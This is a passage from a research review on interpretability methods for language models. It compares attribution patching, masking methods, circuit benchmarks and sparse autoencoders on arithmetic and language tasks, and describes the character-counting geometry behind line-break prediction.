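They attribute most of the error to the network's later layers, not to the nonlinearity of the patched component itself, because the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Another of their results fits this explanation poorly. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% when they patched an MLP neuron just before its activation function and 4% when they patched it just after. Only the neuron's own nonlinearity lies between those two points, so it must account for much of the difference. In attribution patching on arithmetic neurons,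 the choice between these two points may therefore matter more than the choice of task.

### Correcting the rest from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use measured errors instead of second derivatives. They found that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. They therefore apply activation patching to a small, representative sample of components, take the median error and add it to every unchecked estimate. They use their remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimated effects.

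Measuring 256 of the 14,336 MLP neurons in a layer of Gemma 2 9B, and using the results to correct the estimates, reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with spending the same computing time on exact measurements of only the neurons with the largest estimates. The reduction was 11–24% in Qwen3 14B and 14–18% in Qwen3 32B. The sample has to be representative. Basing the correction on the neurons with the largest estimates increased the average error in eight of nine settings.

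The error in a component's estimated effect also tends to recur across prompts for the same task, so measuring the effect on some prompts can correct the estimated average on others. For factual recall, this correction reduced the error of the averages by 75–79% in two Qwen models. For the name task in Qwen2.5 7B, it increased the error by 52%, probably because the researchers had measured components mainly on prompts where their estimated effects were large.

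Zhang and colleagues used the name task, factual recall and subject–verb agreement. Neither paper tested whether attribution patching is less accurate on arithmetic than on language. Naganna and colleagues must have computed both estimated and measured effects of their top neurons for bare sums and word problems, so part of this comparison might need little new work.

### The gradient exaggerates fast changes

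Attribution patching needs a smooth function to be accurate, but gradients can also detect structure that changes sharply. The slope of sin(ωx) at 0 is ω, so a faster wave produces a larger gradient.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, analyse this effect for image classifiers. A common way to explain a classification is to compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel and display it as a heat map. These maps are often grainy, so researchers average the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added, a method called SmoothGrad. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that taking the gradient amplifies high frequencies and that adding noise suppresses them. Frequency here means how fast the class score changes as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the pattern in the image is.

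Suppose the score depends on pixel A through sin(x) and on pixel B through 0.1 sin(50x), where x is the pixel's value. The second wave has one tenth the amplitude of the first but 50 times the frequency. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the gradient at x = 0 of a wave with angular frequency ω by exp(−ω²σ²/2).

| Noise σ | Gradient for pixel A | Gradient for pixel B |
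|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 3.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.00002 |

Without noise, pixel B appears five times as important as pixel A, even though it can change the score by only a tenth as much. With noise of σ = 0.1, pixel B appears irrelevant. The ranking therefore depends on the noise level, which researchers often choose by eye.

The two effects together form a band-pass filter, which lets through a range of frequencies and suppresses those above and below it. When SmoothGrad averages squared gradients, the weight given to a component of the score with ν cycles per unit of pixel value is

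weight(ν) ∝ ν² exp(−8π²σ²ν²)

The first factor comes from the gradient and the second from the noise. The weight is zero for a constant, peaks at about ν = 0.11/σ and then falls towards zero. With σ = 0.1 the explanation mostly shows components with about 1.1 cycles per unit, and with σ = 0.5 it mostly shows those with about 0.2. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest either choosing the noise level that best matches the classifier's spectrum or averaging over many levels.

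They treat integrated gradients as another kind of smoothing, one that averages the gradient evenly along the line from a chosen baseline to the input. The sign of the result can depend on the line's length. For sin(x), the average slope is 0.05 from 0 to 3 and −0.19 from 0 to 4. Both values are correct for their endpoints, but a negative sign doesn't show that the feature always counts against the prediction.

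Smoothing a grainy gradient map can also remove real information about the network. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise identical networks with smoother and sharper versions of ReLU. The sharper versions gave grainier gradient maps. Some of the apparent noise therefore reflects sharp transitions in the network, and a smoothed map describes a smoother function than the one the network computes.

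The experiments in both papers use images, whose pixel values can vary continuously. Digit tokens have no such scale, so the filter formula does not directly predict how gradients behave on text. The analysis does show that gradient methods respond to more than smooth structure. A raw gradient is more likely to exaggerate a fast component than to miss it, although the smoothing that researchers add afterwards can remove it.

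### Hiding parts of the input

ProxySPEX, the masking method of Butler and colleagues, hides parts of the input and needs no gradients. It is a cheaper successor to one that Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SPEX*. Both methods describe the output f as a sum of products:

f ≈ Σ F(T) × (product of xᵢ for all i in T)

Each xᵢ is +1 if part i is hidden and −1 if it is visible. T is a group of parts, and F(T) is the strength of their interaction. This expansion over bits is the same one that defines degree. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" are positive only as a pair. A product term can show this, while a linear method gives each word a separate score.

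With n parts there are 2ⁿ possible groups, so a search is only practical if the groups that matter are few and small. SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, like those used to repair damaged digital messages. Each strong interaction leaves a distinctive pattern in the outputs, and a decoder identifies the group from that pattern. For 100 parts, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model. ProxySPEX also assumes that a strong interaction comes with strong interactions among its subsets. It uses random masks, fits decision trees to the outputs and reads the product terms from the trees. Butler and colleagues report that its explanations are as accurate as those of SPEX, with about a tenth as many runs.

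Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, on questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), and on questions that require counting, sorting or adding facts from a paragraph (DROP). Inputs had up to about 1,000 words or sentences, depending on the task. Butler and colleagues used inputs of 256–512 words for the reviews and DROP and 64–128 sentences for HotpotQA. They added an image-captioning task with 60–85 image patches and words.

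For these methods, faithfulness is the share of the variance in the model's output that the fitted function explains on new random masks. Kang and colleagues report an improvement in faithfulness of about 20% over methods that score each part separately, and Butler and colleagues report 15–25%. On film reviews and captions, SPEX could explain more than 90% of the variance when given enough masks. The assumption behind ProxySPEX also usually held on this data, since removing one part from a strong interaction left a group that was itself among the strongest interactions more than 80% of the time.

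DROP is the closest of these tasks to arithmetic, and product terms improved on linear explanations there too. This doesn't show whether discrete reasoning makes masking methods less accurate, because the experiments on reviews used a different model.

Masking can also be applied to components of the network. Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on history questions. Interactions between heads accounted for more of the variation in later layers. The model was more accurate when they used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep than when they used a linear fit. So even on a language task, the effects of components do not simply add up. Attribution patching cannot show this because it scores each component separately.

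### Parity of the mask and parity of the input

Suppose a model's output depends on whether the number of hidden parts is odd or even. With 20 parts, the expansion has a single term, of degree 20. This function is as sparse as possible, but it violates the assumption of low degree. The decoder in SPEX is guaranteed to find a group only if the group's size plus the number of errors in its pattern is at most a chosen limit, which Kang and colleagues set to 5. SPEX would therefore probably find nothing and explain almost none of the variance. Raising the limit to 20 could solve the problem, but it would require about four times as many masks, and a user would have to suspect a large interaction in advance.

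ProxySPEX would fail on a parity function for a different reason. Its decision trees start by looking for a single part of the input whose presence changes the average output, and a parity function has no such part. Butler and colleagues simulated a milder case, with ten random interactions of five parts each and none of the smaller interactions that ProxySPEX expects, and the trees did badly.

But a model that computes the parity of its input does not necessarily produce a parity function of the masks. Suppose it reads a string of 20 bits and treats a hidden bit as 0. Hiding a 0 then changes nothing, while hiding a 1 flips the answer. The degree of the function of the masks is therefore the number of 1s in the string, which varies between inputs even though the model and the task stay the same. SPEX can recover the function if the string contains three 1s, but probably not if it contains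 twenty. If it contains none, the output never changes and there is nothing to explain.

Suppose a model answers 36 + 59 correctly only when it can see all four digits, and its output scores 1 if it gives 95 and 0 otherwise. Over all 16 masks, terms for individual digits explain 27% of the variance in the score, and adding terms for pairs raises this to 67%. A history question that requires four separate sentences would produce the same function and percentages. Carrying doesn't affect the result, because hiding a digit removes information without creating a different sum. To test how sharply the model's answer depends on the digits, a researcher would have to replace them with other digits instead of hiding them.

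## The same methods scored on language and arithmetic tasks

Few of the experiments so far apply one method to one model on both kinds of task and score the results on the same scale. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, comes closest. In its name task, which is similar to the one Cunningham and colleagues used, the model has to name the recipient of a gift. In the arithmetic task, the model has to add or subtract two numbers of up to two digits, in phrasings that range from full questions to bare equations. One multiple-choice task states the colour of an object and then asks for it, so the model needs no outside knowledge. Another consists of school science questions, divided into an easy and a hard set.

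The four language models in the benchmark differ greatly in what they can do:

| Model | Names | Addition | Subtraction | Multiple choice | Easy science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

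Llama's 0.71 on names is misleadingly low, because the model always picks the right name when choosing between the two. The arithmetic scores are a more serious problem. Qwen gets almost every name right but nearly two thirds of the additions wrong, so it may have no clean addition algorithm to find. Mueller and colleagues searched for arithmetic circuits only in Llama because Gemma and Qwen split numbers into digits and need several tokens per answer, not because of Qwen's errors. The comparison of circuits therefore depends on a single model, though that model is good at both kinds of task.

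### Circuit scores in Llama

Each method ranks the connections between a model's components by importance. Mueller and colleagues then build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of all connections, and plot faithfulness against size. They calculate two scores from this curve. The performance score is the area under it, which is large when small circuits strongly favour the right answer. It can exceed 1 if the circuits leave out components that make the right answer less likely. The distance score is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so it is 0 if circuits of every size behave like the full model.

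A method would have a distance of 0.75 and a performance of 0.25 if its circuits recovered nothing until they contained half of the connections, then improved steadily to match the full model at 100%. Randomly chosen circuits have almost exactly these scores. The table gives the distance for Llama 3.1 8B, and lower distances are better.

| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Easy science | Hard science |
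|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

One of the two versions with integrated gradients changes only the input embeddings, and the other changes the activations of each layer in turn. The information flow routes method keeps a connection if the output of one component closely resembles the input of the next, and it involves no intervention.

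Every method did at least as well on arithmetic as on names, and better than on the multiple-choice and science questions. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But the reason may have little to do with the computation each task requires. All the arithmetic prompts follow six templates, while the science questions vary widely in wording and subject, and the multiple-choice task had only 110 training examples.

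Plain attribution patching has a weakness that shows up in the performance score but not in the distance. It scored 0.55 on arithmetic, its lowest result on any of Llama's tasks, and using integrated gradients on the inputs raised this to 0.99. Mueller and colleagues select the connections with the most positive estimated effects for the performance score, but those with the largest effects of either sign for the distance. Plain attribution patching therefore seems to find the connections that matter for arithmetic but to get the sign of some of them wrong, which a straight-line estimate can easily do on a curved function. The mistake is not specific to arithmetic, since the same change to the method raised the score on names from 0.85 to 2.08.

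*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to improve on these results. Averaging the scores of several methods worked well for circuits, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign when the researchers resampled the training examples. One team discarded connections this way and also used a better method of selecting them. Its performance score in Llama was 2.39 on names (compared with 2.08 for integrated gradients), 1.22 on multiple choice (1.05) and 1.04 on arithmetic (0.99). But the same submission had a distance of 0.45 on multiple choice, far worse than the 0.09 of plain attribution patching.

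A method can also have a low distance even if its small circuits are unfaithful. The area covers all sizes from 0 to 100% of the connections, so circuits below 5% make up only a twentieth of the range. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0.6 up to that size and matched the model from 10% onwards, their distance would still be only 0.03. Small circuits are the ones researchers hope to understand, and a difference between arithmetic and grammar appears at those sizes.

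### Arithmetic and grammar circuits

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) applied one method, attribution patching with integrated gradients, to ten tasks and five models. Each task had 500 pairs of original and corrupted inputs. The arithmetic tasks were calculations with three terms, such as 2 * 1 + 3, written either in numerals or in words. For comparison, the models had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, choose "he" or "she", and name the category of a thing, such as "flower" for roses. In another task, the models only had to spell out the same arithmetic expressions in words.

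The researchers took the top 2.5% of connections for each task and tested how well that circuit performed every other task. These are some of the faithfulness scores for Qwen3 8B:

| Circuit from | Sums in numerals | Sums in words | Spelling out | Verbs | Pronouns | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
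| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Verbs | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pronouns | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Categories | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The circuits for numerals and for number words are nearly interchangeable, which is consistent with the late neurons that Naganna and colleagues found in both formats. Their connections also overlap more than those of most other pairs of circuits, although overlap is low in general. Neither circuit helps with verbs or pronouns. Kisako and colleagues conclude that models process arithmetic and language in largely separate circuits.

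The table supports a weaker conclusion. Language tasks often don't share circuits with each other either. The circuit for categories recovers 0.07 of the behaviour on verbs but 0.29 on sums. The separation is also lopsided, because the three language circuits recover between 0.23 and 0.29 on sums, where the sums' own circuits recover at most about 0.6. The circuit for spelling out an expression, which involves no calculation, recovers 80% as much as the arithmetic circuit on sums in numerals. Much of an arithmetic circuit at this size may therefore just read the numbers. When the comparison instead used the smallest circuit for each task with a faithfulness above 0.85, the spelling circuits transferred less, and arithmetic remained separate from grammar.

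Two further tasks tested whether language and arithmetic have the handling of nested structure in common. In one, the model had to find the part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in 6 + 2 * 5. In the other, it had to find the head word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. In Qwen3 8B, each circuit, when applied to the other task, was less than a third as faithful as that task's own circuit. The circuit for finding the first calculation also did poorly on sums. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may not parse an expression as a separate step before calculating, and could instead combine several terms at once.

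Arithmetic needs larger circuits than grammar to reach a score of 0.85. With 2.5% of the connections, the circuits for verbs and pronouns scored 0.88 to 1.60 in all five models, while the circuits for sums scored only 0.41 to 0.61 in numerals and 0.31 to 0.60 in words. This is the clearest result in favour of the hypothesis. A lack of competence does not explain it, since Llama 3.1 8B solved 96% of the sums in numerals, yet its circuit scored only 0.58.

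Circuits for spelling out expressions scored at least 0.92, so the presence of digits does not explain the difference in scores either. The scores also don't divide neatly between arithmetic and language, since the category task reached 0.85 only in Qwen3 8B and fell to 0.43 in Gemma 2 2B. Kisako and colleagues also included word problems, on which four of the five models had circuits scoring above 0.9 although those models solved only 11% to 37% of the problems. A circuit can score highly by reproducing a model's wrong answers because faithfulness compares the circuit with the model, not with the right answer.

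Llama's 0.58 seems to contradict the benchmark results, where a distance can round to 0.00 only if faithfulness is at least 0.75 with 2% of the connections. The most obvious difference is that Mueller and colleagues used sums with two numbers, while Kisako and colleagues used three, with multiplication and an order of operations. If circuits grow with the number of steps, the comparison with verb agreement, which takes roughly one step, partly measures the length of the computation. A language task with several dependent steps would be a better control.

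### How far a circuit belongs to its task

All of these comparisons treat the circuit for a task as a fixed thing to be found. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show how much it depends on the examples. They mixed additions with a task about objects in boxes, where the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one. In an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, with 5% of the connections, the results were:

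| Circuit from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two tasks rely on different connections, yet a single circuit for their mixture is faithful to both. Nearly all of its connections also occur in at least one of the separate circuits, so it is a union of two mechanisms. A researcher who mistook the mixture for a single task could not detect the error from the faithfulness score. If a model adds with many partial rules, a circuit for "addition" could likewise be a union of several mechanisms.

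Rai and colleagues then looked for such mixtures within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task that differed in wording, complexity or subject, and found a circuit for each variant. They tested each circuit on the task's other variants to see whether it worked about as well as the circuits found for those variants.

| Task | Works in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
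| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Circuits for the name task, the standard example from language, transferred worst. On Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. All five pairs for addition come from one model, which is too little evidence to show that addition is more uniform. But there is no sign that each language task has a single mechanism while arithmetic has many.

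Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are specific to one task. They found circuits for six tasks in five models, first using attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units and then using individual MLP neurons. With the larger units and integrated gradients, a median of 89% of a single example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. But disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. With neurons, the difference was 29.4 points, but only about 4% of a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples.

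Addition was an exception, with a more distinct mechanism than any of the language tasks at the level of heads and blocks. Li and Subramani compared circuits in pairs and disabled only the heads and blocks that one circuit had and the other lacked. Disabling the parts exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For every other task, disabling its exclusive parts reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. Boolean logic, the other algorithmic task, also showed no selective effect, but the models solved only 57% to 88% of its problems, each of which had two possible answers.

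This agrees with the separation that Kisako and colleagues found. The different units may explain why they also found separation among language tasks, since two tasks can use the same MLP block through different connections. Li and Subramani also give a reason to repeat the comparison with another method, because in their results the choice of method changed a circuit more than the choice of task did. When they replaced integrated gradients with a method that propagates relevance backwards through the network, the two circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the integrated-gradients circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

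### The search for a carry

A circuit shows where a computation takes place but not what the activations there represent. In the second half of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues propose a variable that the model might compute and test whether a method can find it. For addition, the variable is the carry, which is present in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If a method has found the features that represent the carry, copying only those features from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

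The strongest method, distributed alignment search, trains a set of directions until swapping them has the predicted effect. The alternatives learn which existing units to swap, either individual numbers in the activation (which Mueller and colleagues call neurons) or SAE latents. The table shows the average score over Llama's layers, with the best layer in brackets. The language variables are the position of the right option, the letter of that option and the country of a city.

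| Method | Carry | Multiple choice: position | Multiple choice: letter | Easy science: position | Easy science: letter | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment search | 54 (65) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 74 (84) | 88 (99) | 58 (64) |
| Neurons | 47 (58) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 69 (82) | 85 (100) | 53 (59) |
| SAE latents | 38 (55) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 55 (67) | 74 (94) | 50 (57) |
| Whole activation | 35 (45) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 47 (72) | 68 (100) | 47 (53) |

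The carry has the lowest averages, and the country's are only slightly higher. But a method that changed nothing would score about 50% on the country, because half of the swaps should leave the answer as it is, and only about 25% on the carry. Relative to these baselines, alignment search achieved more on the carry than on the country.

Even so, alignment search probably did not find features that represent the carry. Half of the test pairs resemble 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Removing the carry from the first sum should change its answer from 92 to 82, but so should copying the tens digit from the second sum's answer, which is 82. On random pairs, where changing the carry and copying the tens digit should give different answers, alignment search failed completely. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the features it found most likely represent the tens digit of the answer.

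They suggest that the model may represent the carry non-linearly or may have no carry at all. The second explanation is plausible because neither rotating around circles nor combining the sum's rough size with its last digit requires a carry. If Llama adds in either of these ways, the low score reflects a wrong guess about the algorithm and doesn't measure how well these methods work on arithmetic. A better test would use a variable for which there is independent evidence, such as the last digit of the sum.

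One team in the competition widened this gap by passing the features through a simple non-linear function during training. According to Arad and colleagues, this raised Llama's average from 58 to 70 for a city's country, from 75 to 84 for its continent and from 63 to 72 for its language. For the carry, the average went from 54 to 53 and the best layer stayed at 65. Arad and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find variables that the model does not contain. A future method that finds a carry would therefore need a control, such as the same search in an untrained network.

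### Sparse autoencoders on ordinary text

SAE latents did worse than neurons on the carry, by 9 points on average. They also did worse on every language variable in the table, by 3 to 14 points, so the gap on the carry does not suggest that SAEs are especially unsuited to arithmetic. In Gemma 2 2B, every method scored at chance on the carry, so the methods cannot be compared there.

SAEs have also disappointed in tests that involve no arithmetic. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers that read SAE latents with classifiers that read activations directly. The tests covered four situations in which interpretable latents should have been an advantage: little training data, few examples of one class, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The classifiers that read latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers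 did not consistently improve on the best combination without them.

The latents' usefulness also varies with the kind of text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. They selected latents using SQuAD, a dataset of questions about passages. On new SQuAD questions, the best single latents were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for a linear probe on the activations. They then tested the same latents and the probe on other datasets.

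The latents chosen on SQuAD did badly on BoolQ, which also pairs passages with questions but has yes-or-no answers. Several of them did well on short lists of equations, where the model is given, for example, the values of n and u and then has to calculate either n / u or n × t. The second is unanswerable because t has no value. Latents chosen on prose thus transferred better to equations than to other prose, at least in the later of the two layers tested. In the earlier layer they did much worse on equations, although that layer contained other latents that worked well but that the search on SQuAD had not selected. Recognising a missing value requires no arithmetic, so the good result on equations does not show that SAEs can represent the steps of a calculation.

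## Counting characters in a line: sparse features on a curve

Models also have to do exact calculations when processing ordinary prose. Emails, court rulings and source code often have a fixed maximum line width, and a model that predicts such text must determine when the next word no longer fits. Its input tokens aren't labelled with their length in characters. The character count of the current line grows with nearly every token and resets to zero at each line break, so it changes quickly from token to token.

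*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku performs this task. The researchers rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the line breaks in the right places with high probability. To find features, they used a crosscoder with 10 million latents, which is similar to an SAE but covers several layers at once.

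### From token lengths to a line break

In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

The model first has to count the characters in the line. Several attention heads in the first layer attend to the last line break for a few tokens and then spread their attention over recent tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so a head that attends to the line break for the first four tokens contributes an estimate of about 4 × 4 = 16 characters, which it corrects if the tokens are unusually long or short. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the outputs lies on a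 curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention affects the count about four times as much as the MLPs do.

The model stores the line width on a second curve, at the line-break tokens. An attention head compares the character count with this width by multiplying the activations of the current token and the line break by its weights, then taking the dot product of the results, which determines how strongly it attends to the line break. In what the researchers call a boundary head, these weights rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The rotation raises the highest cosine similarity between a count direction and a width direction from about 0.25 to nearly 1. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the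 current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

This would not work if the model stored each number as a length along a single direction, because the dot product would just be the product of the two numbers. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100 with 8 characters left, and a count of 60 and a width of 100 would give 6,000 with 40 left. On a circle, the dot product depends on the difference between the two angles, so it can peak at a chosen number of remaining characters.

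One boundary head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters left in the line as with 17, so a single head is not enough to determine how many remain. Other heads use different offsets, and together the heads place the number of remaining characters on a curve that lies mostly in two dimensions.

Late in the network, the model combines this number with the length of the word it is about to predict. It represents the two quantities along nearly perpendicular sets of directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. When Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text, it ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time. Some of its errors occurred because the model predicted the wrong word.

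### Changing the count

The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Deleting these dimensions in an early layer greatly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, they replaced the activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, changed whether the model broke the line.

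They also used the mechanism to predict a mistake. In records of code changes, some of the heads that normally attend to the last line break attend instead to the string "@@", which marks a new starting point. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried, most had only a moderate effect. The few very disruptive ones mostly resembled code or delimiters, and many of those also changed the attention of the counting heads.

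### Why the curve ripples

The curve of counts twists through all six dimensions and appears to ripple when viewed in three. Gurnee and colleagues explain this shape as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping many counts distinguishable.

Suppose a model has to store 150 counts as vectors no longer than 1. On a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are only 0.013 apart. Around a circle of radius 1, they are 0.042 apart. Adding sine and cosine pairs that complete two and three cycles over the same range, then rescaling the vectors to length 1, increases the distance to 0.090 and uses six dimensions in total. With 150 dimensions, every count could have its own direction, at a distance of 1.41 from all the others, but that would take up far too much of the activation.

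The fast waves separate neighbouring counts the most because they change most from one count to the next. The slow waves distinguish counts that are far apart, as the longer periods do for numbers.

The fast waves also have a side effect. For two counts that differ by d, the cosine similarity with three equal waves is

similarity = ⅓ (cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ), where θ = 360° × d/150

| Difference between counts | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 75 |
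|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wave | 1 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.31 | −0.50 | −1 |
| Three waves | 1 | 0.63 | −0.08 | −0.44 | 0 | −0.33 |

With three waves, the similarity falls much faster, but then rises and falls again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and found it in the average activations, in their probes and in the directions of the latents. It also appeared in a simulation without a language model, where 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their near neighbours and repelled the rest. The model's curve is only approximately made of waves, partly because the model represents large counts more coarsely than small ones. Still, waves explain at most 10% less of the variance than the best choice of the same number of dimensions.

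Ripples also appear in how models represent dates, where there is another explanation based on the training text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them. They prove that simple word embeddings trained on such text consist of sines and cosines of the date, in which faster waves are weaker. The slow waves form the circle or open loop, and the fast ones are the ripples. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including that of a sphere. This explanation fits words for months and years better than character counts, because the text never states those counts.

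Under either explanation, a researcher who keeps only the two strongest components will see a smooth loop and discard the fast waves that separate neighbouring values. Karkada and colleagues found that a linear probe for the year became more precise with each faster wave it could use.

### Ten latents or one curve

In the crosscoder, ten latents represent the character count. In the aluminum example, one latent is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65, so their ranges overlap. For most counts, two latents are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Latents for higher counts have wider ranges. Rebuilding the activations from these ten latents closely reproduces the curve, with slight kinks at the latents' own directions.

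So the sparse method found the count, in much the same way as an SAE covers the torus in a modular-addition network. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone, and made little progress. They had trained straight-line probes, had not yet separated the character count from the line width, and did not expect the model to store the width only at line breaks. An attribution graph built from the latents then showed them which quantities to look for and where.

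Once the researchers knew what to look for, a linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. The probe works because the curve advances along one direction while it winds through the others. But the high score did not reveal the curve, so a researcher who stopped there would have missed the rotation that the boundary heads perform.

The latents were confusing at first too. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading the texts that activated them most did not reveal how they differed. Their roles became clear only when the researchers plotted each latent's activity against the character count in the rewrapped text.

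Gurnee and colleagues think that the latents and the attribution graph may give a true but needlessly complicated description of the computation, a problem they call a "complexity tax". The entries multiply, as they do in the lookup table for modular addition. Ten latents for the count and ten for the line width would make up to 100 pairs, whereas the geometric description has a single rotation.

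The geometric description is not always available. Finding it took the researchers a lot of time and required knowing that the variable was a count, so that they could average the activations for each value. They relied on latents alone for the parts of the task that concern meaning, such as choosing the word "aluminum".

One concern is that a larger dictionary might use its extra latents to divide a common curve into ever finer pieces. That did not seem to happen in this study, since crosscoders of different sizes divided the count into very similar ranges. There was some splitting by other properties of the line. Three latents covered roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters, but one was active at every line width, one was more active on wide lines and one was more active on lines that were almost full. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*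 offers a possible reason why ever finer division of a curve might be limited in practice. SAEs stopped adding pieces early when the toy data varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle.

### The same curve in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on it. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same curve in open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and checked how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged. They then trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the character count and examined the layer where the probe worked best.

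| Model | Correct line breaks | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |

In most of the models, the counts lay in order along a smooth curve. GPT-2 was the clear exception. Its four sizes predicted only 12.3% to 19.7% of the line breaks, and its probe reached an R² of 0.363. The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410M, so size doesn't explain the difference. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the difference comes from the training text.

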